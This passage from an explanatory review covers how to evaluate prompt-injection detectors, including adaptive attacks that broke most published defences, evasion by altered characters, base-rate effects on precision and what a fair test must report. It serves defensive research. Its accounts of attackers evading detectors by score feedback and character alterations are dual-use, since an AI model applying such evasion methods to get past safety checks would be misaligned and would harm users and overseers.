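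These success rates may not apply to everyday attacks, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with ample computing power and gave their program access to the detector's scores. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may get no feedback. The researchers consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Two studies report better results against adaptive attacks. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a language model as the detector. Its error rates stayed low against the five most successful attacks from an automated program that generated new attacks based on which earlier ones had worked. *PIShield* (2025) applies a simple classifier to the numbers that a language model computes internally while processing a text. Its developers searched for injections that would both evade the classifier and control the target model, but the classifier missed few of them. The developers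 suggest that changes that hide an instruction from the classifier may also weaken its effect on the model.

That would be an advantage over a separate small encoder, which can misread a word that the target model understands. However, the teams behind *PromptArmor* and *PIShield* tested their own defences. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. The results for *PromptArmor* and *PIShield* are promising, but they are weak evidence until outsiders have seriously tried to break both defences.

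*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector which scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks bypassed each of eight defences more than half the time. The claim is plausible, but a study of defences that failed can't show how much extra effort each improvement would have required from the attacker.

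Other evidence supports checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This approach suits secrets because the exact text to block is known in advance. It would not help with the lender's email, since a recommendation contains no fixed string to search for.

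### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an application screens 1,000,000 texts, of which 1,000 are attacks. With the recall that Meta reports for Prompt Guard 2 at a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches 975 attacks and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless texts. The share of its alarms that are real attacks, called precision, is

$$\frac{975}{975 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.9\%$$

Now suppose that attackers alter their texts and recall falls to 30%, close to what *PIDS-Bench* measured for Prompt Guard 2 on altered injections. The detector catches only 300 attacks but still raises 9,990 false alarms. The total number of alarms falls by just 6%, so someone who monitors only that total might not notice that 675 more attacks are getting through.

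| Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0.1% | 975 | 999 | 49.4% |
| 97.5% | 1% | 975 | 9,990 | 8.9% |
| 30% | 1% | 300 | 9,990 | 2.9% |
| 97.5% | 15% | 975 | 149,850 | 0.6% |

The last row uses a false positive rate close to that of the best language-model detector in *BrowseSafe++*. At that rate, the application would block about one in seven harmless texts. It would need a false positive rate of roughly 0.1% for about half of its alarms to be real. Because harmless texts far outnumber attacks, a small increase in false positives can outweigh a large gain in recall.

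### What a fair test has to report

A test of altered characters needs four error rates, all at the same threshold and on the same texts before and after alteration:

| | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | Baseline miss rate | Evasion rate |
| Benign texts flagged | Ordinary false positive rate | False positive rate on altered text |

The fourth rate is the one that studies most often leave out. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, shows why it matters. One method, which judges a text by how predictable its words are, wrongly accused 1% of human writers. After the researchers inserted zero-width characters into the human texts, that figure rose to 98.5%. A test that altered only the AI-written texts could have mistaken this indiscriminate suspicion for excellent detection. (Cleaning the text brought the rate back to 1%.)

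Researchers should choose the threshold on separate texts and publish it. In *PIDS-Bench*, the best threshold for one type of detector ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A threshold that suits one version of a detector may therefore be wrong after retraining, even if the developer changes nothing else.

The number of benign texts also has to match the precision that the application needs. If the true false positive rate is $p$ and a test uses $n$ independent benign texts, the standard error of the measured rate is

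$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 1% and 1,000 texts, this gives a 95% range of about 0.4% to 1.6%. In the example above, that means roughly 4,000 to 16,000 false alarms. With 100,000 texts, the range narrows to between 0.94% and 1.06%.

Averages over many alterations can hide the failures that matter most. A fair test gives separate results for each alteration, states which ones the detector saw in training, and checks for training examples that reappear in the test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*'s developers found that at least 27.1% of their Russian prompt-injection test overlapped with the training data, so the model's 99.9% recall on that test is hard to interpret.

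A test also has to establish which attacks work on the target model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) measures detection separately for successful and unsuccessful attacks. It uses 2,000 attacks for each of two models, including versions strengthened after earlier attempts had failed, but only 800 succeeded on a Qwen model and 569 on a Gemma model. A detector that caught every failed attack on Gemma and missed every successful one could still have a recall of 72%.

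Researchers should run this check on the altered text, using the complete application with any cleaning, splitting into segments and length limits.

Finally, the test should include attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. A success rate is meaningful only alongside the number of attempts allowed and the feedback given after each one. An attacker who gets ten thousand attempts and sees a confidence score each time is a much greater threat than one who gets ten attempts and no feedback. An application that never shows senders its verdicts may face mostly attackers of the second kind.
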